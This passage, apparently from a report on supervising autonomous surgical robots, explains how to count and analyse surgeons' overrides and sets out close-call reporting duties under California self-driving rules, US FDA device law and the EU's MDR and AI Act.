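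**1.5 + 3 × √1.5 = 5.2**

A block with six or more overrides would therefore trigger a review. This threshold works well for detecting a sudden jump but can miss a moderate rise that persists.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better at finding a persistent rise because it carries the excess from one block to the next. After each block, the hospital adds the number of overrides and subtracts 2, a value between the old average of 1.5 and the 3 that a doubled rate would produce. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. An alarm sounds at 5. The 22 overrides after the update might have arrived like this:

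| Procedures since the update | Overrides in the block | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 150 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 4 | 2 |
| 250 | 3 | 3 |
| 300 | 2 | 3 |
| 350 | 4 | 5 (alarm) |
| 400 | 3 | 6 |

No block reaches six, so the control chart never triggers a review. The CUSUM signals after 350 procedures. With these settings, it would take about 270 procedures on average to detect a doubling of the rate, and it would give a false alarm about once in 4,800 procedures if the rate stayed at 3%.

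The alarm is compatible with the p of 0.12 because the CUSUM treats the old rate of 3% as exact, while the test allows for the possibility that the first 400 procedures were lucky. If the true rate had been 5% all along, the alarm would eventually have sounded without any change in the robot. An alarm is a good reason to open the records, and perhaps to pause the update at other hospitals, but it doesn't prove that the robot got worse.

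### When the count changes but the robot does not

**More reports may mean better reporting.** Staff leave many close calls unreported, so a count can rise a lot just because they report a larger share. Suppose the training for the update also reminded surgeons to explain every stop, and the share of necessary overrides that reached reviewers rose from 60% to 88%. The true numbers would then be 20 before the update and 25 after it, a rise of 25% rather than the 83% in the records.

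The robot's log can help check for this. If the number of logged emergency stops stayed level while staff explained more of them, better reporting is the more likely cause.

**Once the surgeon has stopped a cut, nobody can observe whether it would have injured the patient.** "Necessary" is therefore the reviewers' judgment, even with a counterfactual replay. If they use the word whenever harm was more likely than not, and judge correctly, Robot A's 22 necessary overrides prevented between 11 and 22 injuries on average. Some of the precautionary overrides probably prevented injuries too. The injury count does not help with this estimate, because it was zero both before and after the update.

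**Fewer overrides may mean a less attentive supervisor.** Suppose Robot A creates 24 dangerous situations in 400 procedures, and supervisors stop 22 of them. A year later, the hospital counts only 11 necessary overrides in 400 procedures. Two quite different explanations would produce that number:

| | Dangerous situations | Overrides | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the update | 24 | 22 | 2 |
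| A year later, if the robot improved | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| A year later, if attention slipped | 24 | 11 | 13 |

A low override count can mean that few situations called for an override or that supervisors missed them. To find out which, someone has to look for missed situations, for example by watching a random sample of cuts that nobody stopped. If a hospital rewarded surgeons for low override counts, the counts would be even harder to interpret.

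A count that stays high is just as ambiguous. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes research on self-driving cars in which the technology switched itself off less often over time, while test drivers kept taking over at a high rate. It interprets this as a lack of trust. That may be right, but drivers would also keep taking over if the cars kept making mistakes that the technology could not detect.

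### Do near misses stand in a fixed ratio to injuries?

If near misses and injuries occurred in a fixed ratio, a hospital could count near misses and calculate how many injuries to expect. The idea goes back to Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents using insurance companies' records. He proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

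The best argument for the triangle is that minor and serious accidents often have the same causes. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* gives this reasoning and lists industries that study near misses to find errors and defects, including British railways and Australian mining. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* offers some statistical support, citing work by Marshall and colleagues that confirmed the theory for occupational accidents. It also mentions critics who think accidents are caused mainly by poor management, not workers' actions.

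The evidence for the exact numbers is much weaker. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a guideline for intensive care in India, points out that people call the ratio a law although it was only an estimate. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* gives the figures behind it: 550,000 accidents, of which 1,666 caused fatal or major injuries and 48,334 caused minor ones. The two injury figures add up to exactly 50,000, and dividing 50,000 in the ratio 1 to 29 gives 1,667 and 48,333. Someone seems to have calculated the injury figures from the ratio instead of counting the injuries.

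The same foundry paper misuses the triangle. It reports one sand casting explosion in China since 2001 and infers that 29 accidents with minor injuries and 300 without injury had also occurred, though nobody had observed those 329 accidents.

*Understanding the Sociocognitive Process of Construction Workers' Unsafe Behaviors* reports a computer simulation that produced 9.47 near misses per accident, close to Heinrich's 300 to 30. The researchers used the match as evidence that their simulation was realistic, so it can't also be evidence that Heinrich was right.

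The ratio also depends on what people count as a near miss. According to *Influence of communication determinants*, some researchers include only events that happened without causing harm, while others also include unsafe acts and conditions. The broader definition could multiply the count at the bottom of the triangle without changing the count at the top.

Surgical robots don't appear to follow the ratio either. Alemzadeh and colleagues' study found about 56 malfunctions and 10 injuries for every death, though this is a weak test because the study counts only reported events and not every malfunction is a near miss. The invented Robot A is a clearer counterexample. When supervisors stop 22 of 24 dangerous situations, there are 11 successful overrides for every missed situation. When they stop only 11, missed situations outnumber overrides. The robot is the same in both cases, so no fixed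 ratio could be right for both.

To predict injuries from near misses, a manufacturer would have to measure the ratio of injuries to near misses for one function and one kind of hazard, then measure it again when the software or the supervision changed.

### California's experience with self-driving cars

California has collected the largest public record of people taking over from autonomous machines. Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads have had to report "disengagements" to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined these as cases where the technology failed, or where safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Once a year, each company submitted the cause of each disengagement, the type of road, and whether the car or a person had initiated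 it, along with the miles each car had driven autonomously each month.

These figures were easy to turn into a ranking. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, from a campaign group that opposes limits on Uber's liability, compares three companies for 2025:

| Company | Autonomous test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
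| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Chance doesn't explain these gaps. The Poisson method gives ranges of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles for Zoox and 17,000 to 22,000 for Waymo, which don't overlap. But the ranking doesn't establish that Zoox's cars were safer than Waymo's.

Companies testing self-driving cars disagreed about which disengagements, or takeovers by the human driver, to count. Apple's cars had one every 1.1 miles in the full data, but only one every 2,005 miles when Apple counted just the "important" ones, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). The choice of threshold changed the result by a factor of about 1,800. The regulation defined disengagements, but each company had to judge for itself when safety "required" a takeover.

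Companies also drove in different places. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the data don't record the types of road the cars drove on. Under the regulation, companies had to report the road type at each disengagement but not the miles driven on each type, so nobody could calculate separate rates for freeways and city streets. A hospital would make the same mistake if it recorded which function was running at each override but counted only total procedures.

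Even one company's trend can mislead. Waymo (2019) presented its 2018 rate of one disengagement per 11,017 miles as a 50% reduction. By 2020 Waymo was driving 29,945 miles per disengagement, according to The Robot Report, but the 2025 figure was about a third lower, at 19,234. Waymo's cars may have become worse, but the reports cover only testing, not miles driven under a deployment permit. If Waymo moved its easier driving out of testing, the remaining test miles would be harder.

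In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the California DMV warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Lin and colleagues argue more generally that accuracy alone does not make data that regulators collect to monitor each company a fair basis for comparison. They add that the company usually has the most complete data on its own system and an interest in the result.

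### What California requires now

In April 2026 California adopted rules that replace disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that they covered any deactivation, including routine ones. The old regulation defined disengagement more narrowly, so the DMV's description of what counted seems to have differed from the definition in its own regulation.

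Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies have to report every month:

- each time a test driver took over in response to a system failure, with the time, place and cause
- the miles each car drove autonomously
- hard braking, which means losing at least 3 m/s of speed while slowing at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more
- cases where a driverless car got stuck

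Companies must report a takeover after a system failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. A similar rule would suit surgical robots, because it would stop a manufacturer from using its own simulation to remove events from the count. The braking rule is also worth copying because it depends on measured speeds, so two companies should get the same answer from the same motion. Manufacturers could likewise report every sudden stop or every force above a set limit.

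California's definition of a takeover would transfer less well to surgery, because it requires a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. It would exclude the slipped retractor and perhaps the rolling tumor in event 0417, since the robot followed its plan both times. California has reduced the number of routine takeovers in its data, but it has also left out some that matter. A hospital can avoid this by recording every override and reporting the necessary, precautionary and routine ones separately.

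Regulators also don't have to wait for a reliable rate before they act. In November 2026, California's DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The new rules use that term when a severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation can finish. A hospital could apply the same test to an override in which the robot nearly caused permanent harm, and switch off the function involved while reviewers work out what happened.

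## Which close calls must be reported in the United States

The federal rule for reporting medical device problems, Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, places most reporting duties on manufacturers. A manufacturer must report a close call only if the device malfunctioned and a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A US hospital that switches off a robot's cutting function after a close call may have no legal duty to tell anyone else. The rule covers all medical devices and has no separate provisions for robots or AI.

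### Who has to report, and how quickly

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that meet the test above | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Reportable events that need urgent action to protect the public, or that the FDA has asked for in writing | FDA | 5 work days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
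| Importer | Malfunctions that meet the test | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital | Deaths | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Hospital | Summary of the year's reports | FDA | Once a year |

The online summary *21 CFR Part 803* defines a serious injury as one that threatens the patient's life, does permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. A perforated bowel that surgeons have to repair would qualify.

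The manufacturer has 30 days to report from when it becomes aware of the event, and under eCFR's *§ 803.50* (as of June 2026), it can learn of the event from any source. eCFR's *21 CFR Part 803* (2024) defines becoming aware as the moment an employee acquires information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. That information can be a professional's observation or opinion, according to Chan Robles' *21 C.F.R. Subpart B*. If a company representative is in the operating room when the surgeon presses stop, the 30 days could therefore start immediately.

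CustomsMobile's copy of *§ 803.10*, the section on deadlines, requires hospitals to report only deaths and serious injuries. If a robot's arm moves by itself and the surgeon stops it in time, the hospital doesn't have to report the malfunction to the manufacturer or the FDA. But if a pathologist discovers four days after an operation that the robot cut into a tumor, the hospital may have learned of a serious injury, and its 10 work days to report would begin then.

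Hospitals can report malfunctions voluntarily, but the public data include little of what they send. According to FDA's *MDR Data Files* page, most fields are blank in the main entry for such a report, including those for where the event took place and what anyone did to fix the problem.

The manufacturer must also investigate each event it reports and evaluate the cause, according to FindLaw's *§ 21.803.50*. If the report is incomplete, the company must explain why it is incomplete and how it tried to get the missing information. Filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the event.

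### Three overrides under the malfunction test

In the earlier case, a software fault made the camera arm keep pushing toward the bowel after the surgeon switched following off. The robot clearly failed to perform as intended, and a repeat could perforate the bowel, so the manufacturer should report the fault within 30 days of learning about it. This applies even though the patient was unharmed, because the test is what would be likely to happen if the fault recurred.

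When software works as specified but produces a poor path, it can be unclear whether the event must be reported. In event 0417, the invented kidney operation, the needle followed its plan while the tumor rolled toward it. If the specification requires only that the robot follow the approved plan to within a millimeter, the robot met it, and the manufacturer could conclude that there was no malfunction and nothing to report. But the robot's purpose was to cut around the tumor, so someone else could reasonably conclude that it failed to perform as intended.

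If the needle had entered the tumor and seriously injured the patient, the manufacturer would clearly have had to report the event, even if every component had worked perfectly. Chan Robles' *21 C.F.R. Subpart A* includes inadequate design and user error, as well as malfunction, among the ways a device can cause or contribute to a serious injury. The same design weakness may not be reportable after a close call, when fixing it could still prevent the first injury.

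Nobody has to report a precautionary stop if nothing malfunctioned. For example, a surgeon might reject a planned cut because it looks too deep, and reviewers might later find that the plan was safe. If they find instead that the software confused the kidney with the background, the manufacturer may have a malfunction to assess once it receives their finding.

| Override | Must the hospital report it? | Must the manufacturer report it? |
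|---|---|---|
| Arm keeps moving after the surgeon switches the function off | No | Yes |
| Needle follows a plan that the moving tumor has made unsafe | No | Unclear, because it depends on what "perform as intended" covers |
| Surgeon rejects a plan that turns out to be safe | No | No |

The word "likely" is also hard to apply to a supervised robot. In the earlier estimate for event 0417, the needle would reach the tumor 41% of the time if nobody intervened, and supervisors would miss one such event in ten. A company would put the chance of harm in a recurrence at about 4% if it counted the supervisor's interventions, and at 41% if it didn't. The rule sets no percentage for "likely" and doesn't settle which figure to use.

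The 41% figure seems the better basis. A company that relies on the 4% is treating successful rescues as evidence that the device is safe, although the next supervisor may be less experienced or less attentive. Manufacturers could reply that supervision is part of the device's design, as brakes are part of a car's. That argument is stronger when the device waits for a supervisor to approve its plan than when its needle is already moving through tissue.

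### Where "malfunction" fits a learned model badly

Engineers usually specify a learned model's performance as an average, as with ScoPilot's detection thresholds, so a model can pass despite a single large error. Suppose the specification allows an average error of 3 mm in locating a tumor. If the software is off by 2 mm in 19 patients and by 13 mm in the twentieth, the average error is 2.55 mm and the software passes. The specification gives no basis for calling the 13 mm error a malfunction, even though that error is the one that could injure someone.

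It is also unclear what would count as a recurrence. If a motor fails, the same type of motor can fail the same way in another robot. But if a model loses track of an instrument behind smoke, the chance of recurrence depends on how the malfunction is defined. An error on that exact image will almost certainly not recur, while losing track of instruments in smoke may happen every week. The company chooses the definition and has an interest in choosing the narrower one.

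It is also unclear whether a bad plan counts as a malfunction if the supervisor rejects it. A manufacturer could call it one, or could argue that the robot performed as intended because it showed the plan to a person and waited.

If every rejection were reportable, 1,000 operations would produce 2,500 reports at the rate of 2.5 rejections per operation in Kilmer and colleagues' experiments, and most of the reports would be about the same weakness. The FDA accepts summary reports for some malfunctions, but recent ones have been poor. In the BMJ study that Kenner describes, 57% of them used a code for an adverse event with no identified device or use problem.

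Manufacturers could avoid much of this by specifying limits for single events as well as averages. For example, any planned cut that would pass within 3 mm of the tumor could count as a malfunction, whether or not the supervisor approved it. Engineers could then classify a rejected plan by measuring that distance. A company might set the limit too loosely, so the FDA would have to review it before the robot goes on sale.

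Automatic logs leave another gap because a company's awareness depends on an employee acquiring the information, and a robot may send thousands of override records to a company server where no employee reads them. A company shouldn't benefit from leaving its logs unread. Once it files a report, eCFR's *§ 803.52* requires it to provide the information it knows or could reasonably know, which would seem to include a log in its possession.

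### What the FDA can do with reports

The FDA can begin by asking the manufacturer for more information. It can also demand faster reporting of a particular problem by sending a written request under eCFR's *§ 803.53*. The manufacturer must then report every later event of the same nature within 5 work days, including events involving substantially similar devices, for as long as the request specifies. After the first report of an arm that kept moving, for example, the FDA could learn of each repeat within about a week.

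The 5-day deadline can also apply without a request, if the manufacturer learns that a reportable event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. It may learn this from a trend analysis, so a manufacturer that plots its override records might discover an urgent duty to report that it could not have found in any single record.

Companies start most recalls voluntarily, though the FDA can order one in serious cases. A recalled robot may stay in the hospital. eCFR's *§ 806.2* defines a correction to include repairing, modifying or relabeling a device on site, so a software update that removes a hazard can qualify.

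The FDA can also warn hospitals directly. Its *CDRH New* page for August 28, 2026 lists early alerts about a Boston Scientific catheter and an Avid Medical kit for starting intravenous lines. In a similar alert about a robot, the FDA could tell surgeons to keep suction away from the kidney during a cut while the manufacturer works on a better fix.

For some Class II and III devices, the FDA can order the manufacturer to study the product after it goes on sale. The rule, whose definitions are in eCFR's *§ 822.3*, covers planned, active data collection, whereas Part 803 relies on people to send reports. An ordered study could require the manufacturer to record every override and the total minutes of autonomous motion. Those totals would give an override rate, which individual reports can't provide. The Maestro with ScoPilot is a Class II device, so such an order is at least possible.

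The FDA's MedSun network is a smaller source of reports that may suit close calls better. It collects device reports from more than 300 clinical facilities, which work with the agency to understand problems (FDA, 2026). A member hospital could voluntarily report an override and discuss it with the agency without waiting for an injury.

### MAUDE and its replacement

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year and has made them public in its MAUDE database since 1999. The agency's downloadable files hold 682,402 device records for 2013 and 2,888,001 for 2025. At this volume, reviewers are unlikely to give a single close call much attention unless its codes make it stand out.

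FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the fields in each report, and none is for an override or a near miss. The event type can be a death, a serious injury or a malfunction. The options for the device's operator include dozens of occupations and "device unattended", but not a robot moving by itself under supervision. A reporter would probably choose "physician", and the entry would look the same as one in which the surgeon was moving the instrument.

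The problem codes don't help much either. openFDA, the agency's data service, shows 20,253 uses of "Unintended Movement" between April and August 2026, and 11,850 of "Computer Software Problem". Reporters chose "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available" 15,295 times, more often than the software code. These figures cover all devices, from dental implants to insulin pumps, so they don't show how often robots go wrong.

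In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to replace seven databases for drugs, devices, food and other products. The agency planned to replace MAUDE, its database for medical devices, by the end of May and to publish reports in real time. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, had criticized the reporting of robotic surgery when he was a researcher at Johns Hopkins.

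The changeover seems to have taken longer than planned. *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data*, published on August 18, 2026, still used MAUDE and described it as updated monthly. For now, anyone looking for reports on a robot should search both systems.

The new system should at least be easier to search. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) expects it to include device reports going back to 1986, compared with ten years in MAUDE, and tools for sorting and graphing them. The law firm, which advises manufacturers, warns that outsiders may misread the results. That concern is reasonable, because the number of reports doesn't show the rate at which events occur. The FDA is also retiring some event codes, so a fault could appear to become rarer because its code was dropped.

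AEMS does not change who has to report what, so a close call that the manufacturer does not classify as a malfunction will be missing from the new database, as it was from the old one.

The FDA sometimes lets manufacturers report events they find in registries, health records or insurance claims, and marks those reports in MAUDE with a special number. A similar label in a future robot registry could help researchers separate malfunctions found in robots' logs from those that people reported.

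### Change control plans for software updates

A manufacturer that retrains its model because of override records may need the FDA's permission to release the new version. It can get that permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission each time. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, describe three parts of such a plan, shown here with an invented example for a camera that follows an instrument.

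| Part of the plan | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the company may make | Retrain the model to recognize new instruments, with no change to the arm's speed limits |
| Modification protocol | How the company will make and test each change, with pass marks set beforehand | The new version finds instruments at least as reliably as the old one, and avoids all 40 errors in a held-out set of justified overrides |
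| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | The camera loses fewer instruments, but may follow the wrong one |

Override records can support an update by supplying the held-out test cases in the protocol. These cases are harder than ordinary video because each one shows a situation in which a person had to intervene when the old version was in use.

The records can also stop an update after its release. Robot A, the hypothetical robot with 3 necessary overrides per 100 procedures, would average 6 in its first 200 procedures with new software. A plan could require the manufacturer to restore the old version if the count reaches 11. By the Poisson method, the chance of reaching that limit would be:

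| True rate after the update | Average overrides in 200 procedures | Chance of reaching 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | 4% |
| Doubled | 12 | 65% |
| Tripled | 18 | 97% |

A limit of 11 would miss about a third of updates that doubled the rate. A lower limit would catch more of them but also withdraw more harmless updates. The manufacturer shouldn't decide alone which overrides were necessary, because reclassifying one or two could keep the count at 10. A single override in which the robot nearly caused permanent harm should also pause the release, whatever the count.

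Guzman and colleagues recommend monitoring with intervention thresholds set in advance for moderate-risk devices, and they include the Maestro with ScoPilot in that group. They also propose automated reporting, standard categories for incidents, and clear steps to take when performance falls short. These are recommendations to regulators, not current FDA requirements. Monitoring under these recommendations could include override counts, but the recommendations do not specify them.

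They also point out that when one company makes the robot and another writes the software, it can be unclear who is responsible for monitoring and reporting. A plan could settle this by naming the company that receives the override records and the person who can halt an update.

If a plan covers only retraining, the manufacturer can't use it to add a sensor that tracks the tumor during a cut, which was the strongest fix for event 0417. So the safest response to a close call may take longer to reach hospitals than a weaker one that the plan covers.

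### The 2026 draft guidance and workshop

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before a robotically assisted surgical device goes on sale. It appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on these robots, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). The draft covers teleoperated systems under a practitioner's direct control or supervision. It excludes autonomous robots, as well as systems whose console is outside the operating room, although the FDA notes that some recommendations may be relevant to both.

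The boundary is unclear for robots that do only part of the work themselves. The Maestro has no console and can move the camera by itself, but a surgeon supervises it throughout. A console robot with one automated function could be just as hard to classify. Override records would be most useful for these mixed systems.

The FDA's 50-page draft guidance for surgical robots covers control delays, instrument motion, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labeling and training, among other topics. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) does not list event logs, overrides or near misses among these topics. The draft could still address them under a broader topic such as software, where a requirement to log the intended path would fit.

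Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal tests and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. None of these requests is about recording close calls, though clearer advice on simulation could also help reviewers judge a counterfactual replay.

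The FDA discussed the excluded robots at a public workshop on December 2 and 3, 2026. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) gives the purpose as learning from users' experience and exchanging ideas on how to evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations and future policy among the planned topics. Override records would be relevant to all of this, but neither these descriptions nor RAPS's summary of the meeting mentions them.

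More guidance may follow, since AI and surgical robots are among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Searching for "Super Intelligence" or "SI" as well as "AI" can help readers find it, because federal agencies are switching to the new term under a September 2026 executive order and FDA pages currently use both.

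### Monitoring ideas for generative AI devices

The FDA's most developed recent ideas about monitoring are in its August 18, 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. These devices can give different answers to the same question, and their behavior may change when another company updates the underlying model. The paper could cover a robot that uses a language model to choose its next step, but probably not a camera that only follows an instrument.

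Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes three forms of monitoring after a device goes on sale:

- repeating the benchmark tests periodically
- having clinicians review a sample of the device's outputs
- watching for drift, meaning a gradual decline in performance

Neither Arnold & Porter's summary nor the FDA's announcement mentions override logs or near misses. Reviewing a sample could still catch bad plans that a supervisor approved. A rising share of rejected plans might be an early sign of drift, if the supervisors had not changed.

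The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward. That is easier to defend for software that drafts reports than for a surgical robot. Guzman and colleagues stress that errors in surgery can be immediate and irreversible, with no time to cross-check a wrong recommendation. If the FDA did this for a robot, monitoring based only on injuries would come too late to protect the first patients, so the manufacturer would need to collect records of overrides from the first operation.

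The agency also asked how to divide monitoring between manufacturers, hospitals and others, and whether devices that take several steps on their own need extra oversight. Comments closed on October 19, 2026. The paper is not binding and does not change FDA policy, so for now a manufacturer's duty to report an override depends on Part 803 and its definition of a malfunction.

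## Which close calls must be reported in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union and Great Britain, a manufacturer must report a malfunction that might have led to death or serious harm, even if a surgeon stopped the robot in time. This rule covers more close calls than the US malfunction test because the manufacturer doesn't have to conclude that harm would be likely if the fault recurred. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for medical devices from August 2028.

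### Incidents and serious incidents in EU device law

The main EU rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It defines an incident as a malfunction, or a deterioration in a device's characteristics or performance. The definition also includes inadequate information from the manufacturer, undesirable side effects, and use errors caused by ergonomic features.

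An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health, whether temporary or permanent, or a serious public health threat. A fault that nearly perforated a patient's bowel would qualify.

An event is reportable only if it is an incident, however close the patient came to harm. In the slipped-retractor case, the manufacturer has no incident to report if the robot, its design and its instructions were all adequate.

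Article 87 of the European Union's regulation sets the deadlines, which run from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of the event:

| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 days |
| Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A close call normally has the 15-day deadline, because nobody's health has deteriorated. The manufacturer must report sooner if it establishes before then that the device caused the incident or could reasonably have done so. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

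A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it by the same deadline. This rule is useful for learned models because people can reasonably disagree about whether a single bad output is a malfunction.

The MDR doesn't require hospitals to report, but member states must encourage health professionals and patients to do so. Some countries, including Germany and France, require health professionals to report under national law. When an authority receives a hospital's report, it informs the manufacturer, which must either file its own report or explain why the incident was not serious. The authority can reject that explanation and require a report.

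### When a rise in lesser incidents must be reported

Article 88 of the European Union's regulation covers incidents that are not individually serious. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and has led or may lead to unacceptable risks. Guidance on the European Commission's website applies the same test to these incidents and to expected side effects.

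Robot A's necessary overrides rose from 12 to 22 per 400 procedures. Suppose they all followed small malfunctions that could have caused only minor harm. The statistical significance of the rise depends on the method, since the cumulative sum triggered an alarm but the comparison of the two totals did not reach the usual threshold.

The manufacturer chooses the method but must specify it in advance in its post-market surveillance plan. It also sets the baseline, because the regulation requires the count to be compared with the frequency the manufacturer had foreseen. A company that had predicted such overrides in 6% of procedures could treat 22 in 400, or 5.5%, as no increase. Authorities can assess a trend report themselves, but only after the company has decided to send one.

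The surveillance plan describes how the manufacturer will collect and assess complaints, incidents, user feedback and information about similar devices. The manufacturer is free to include every override in the plan, and the hospital can ask whether it has.

The results go into a periodic safety update report. The manufacturer updates it at least once a year for devices in classes IIb and III, the two highest, and at least every two years for class IIa. A robot that cuts with an electric current would probably be in class IIb. The report has to include sales, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. The manufacturer could easily report frequency of use for a robot that logs its own procedures, although the regulation doesn't require minutes of autonomous motion.

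### EUDAMED is not yet the place to report

The first four modules of EUDAMED, the EU's central database for medical devices, became mandatory on May 28, 2026 (MedTech Europe, *EUDAMED reaches a major milestone*, 2026). They cover companies, device registration, certificates and market surveillance by authorities (BASG, the Austrian regulator, *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED*, 2025).

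Incident reports belong in another module, which the Commission expected to be declared functional in the third quarter of 2026, according to BSI, which certifies devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke expected companies to keep using national reporting systems until that happened, and described a six-month transition for the first four modules. If the same transition applied to the incident module, it would not become mandatory before January 2027, even if it were declared functional on July 1.

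As of December 2026, a manufacturer still reports a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. Researchers have no EU-wide equivalent of MAUDE to search for robots' close calls.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, which EUR-Lex lists as in force, has its strictest product rules for "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical robot is high-risk if it is a safety component of the device, or is itself the device, and if device law requires an outside body to assess that device. Six articles matter most for override records:

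| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logs | Manufacturer | The system can automatically record events relevant to finding risks and monitoring its operation |
| 14, human oversight | Manufacturer | People can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely |
| 19, keeping logs | Manufacturer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
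| 26, users' duties | Hospital | Assign trained supervisors, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and warn others of risks |
| 72, monitoring | Manufacturer | Collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life |
| 73, serious incidents | Manufacturer | Report serious incidents to the authorities, with a much narrower duty for medical devices |

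Article 14 describes the kind of supervision an override depends on. It mentions a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state, and it requires a design that helps supervisors stay aware of automation bias. A manufacturer would have trouble meeting Article 14 with a screen that shows an old image without its age, as in event 0417, the invented kidney operation.

Article 12 is vaguer. It doesn't list the data that surgical robots must log, and it doesn't mention the intended path. A manufacturer might argue that a log of stop signals and alarms is enough, but a reviewer could not use such a log to tell a necessary override from a mistaken one.

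The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for cancer surgery. In event 0417's record, the patient's next scan is due after 12 months. If that scan showed that the tumor had returned, the hospital could have lawfully deleted the log of a cut that seemed normal at the time six months before the scan, unless someone had saved it. Hospitals may keep logs longer, subject to data protection law.

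Article 73 of the AI Act will cover few close calls. The Act generally defines a serious incident as one that has led to harm, while the MDR also includes incidents that "might have led" to it. For medical devices, the Article 73 duty to report is limited to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Planning software for a knee robot that was systematically less accurate for women might be reportable as discrimination. A camera arm that nearly perforated a bowel would have to be reported under the MDR instead.

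A hospital's duty under Article 26 could cover more close calls. If the hospital has reason to think that using the robot as instructed may present an unacceptable risk to health or safety, it must inform the manufacturer and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. One well-documented close call could be reason enough. Hospitals would then have an EU-wide duty to report some hazards before they injure anyone, which the MDR does not impose.

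### What applies to medical devices now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, and enacted changes to the AI Act that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025. It postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. It also removed machinery from the products directly subject to those rules but kept medical devices.

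| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining AI Act duties with those in product law |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping duties manufacturers can limit |
| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for guidance and a template for monitoring plans |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in medical devices, including Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 |
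| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older designs |

Manufacturers of medical robots probably have no duties under Articles 72 and 73 until 2028, although the text doesn't say so explicitly. Both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the article that makes a medical robot high-risk doesn't apply to devices until then. Articles 72 and 73 themselves have formally applied since August 2, 2026, because they are in a different chapter and the postponement doesn't mention them.

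Many robots will be exempt for longer. A manufacturer that sells at least one unit of a robot model before August 2, 2028, can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Retraining a camera model on override records might count as such a change, which would give the manufacturer a reason to delay an improvement. Robots intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless, but the amendment leaves unclear whether a public hospital is a public authority.

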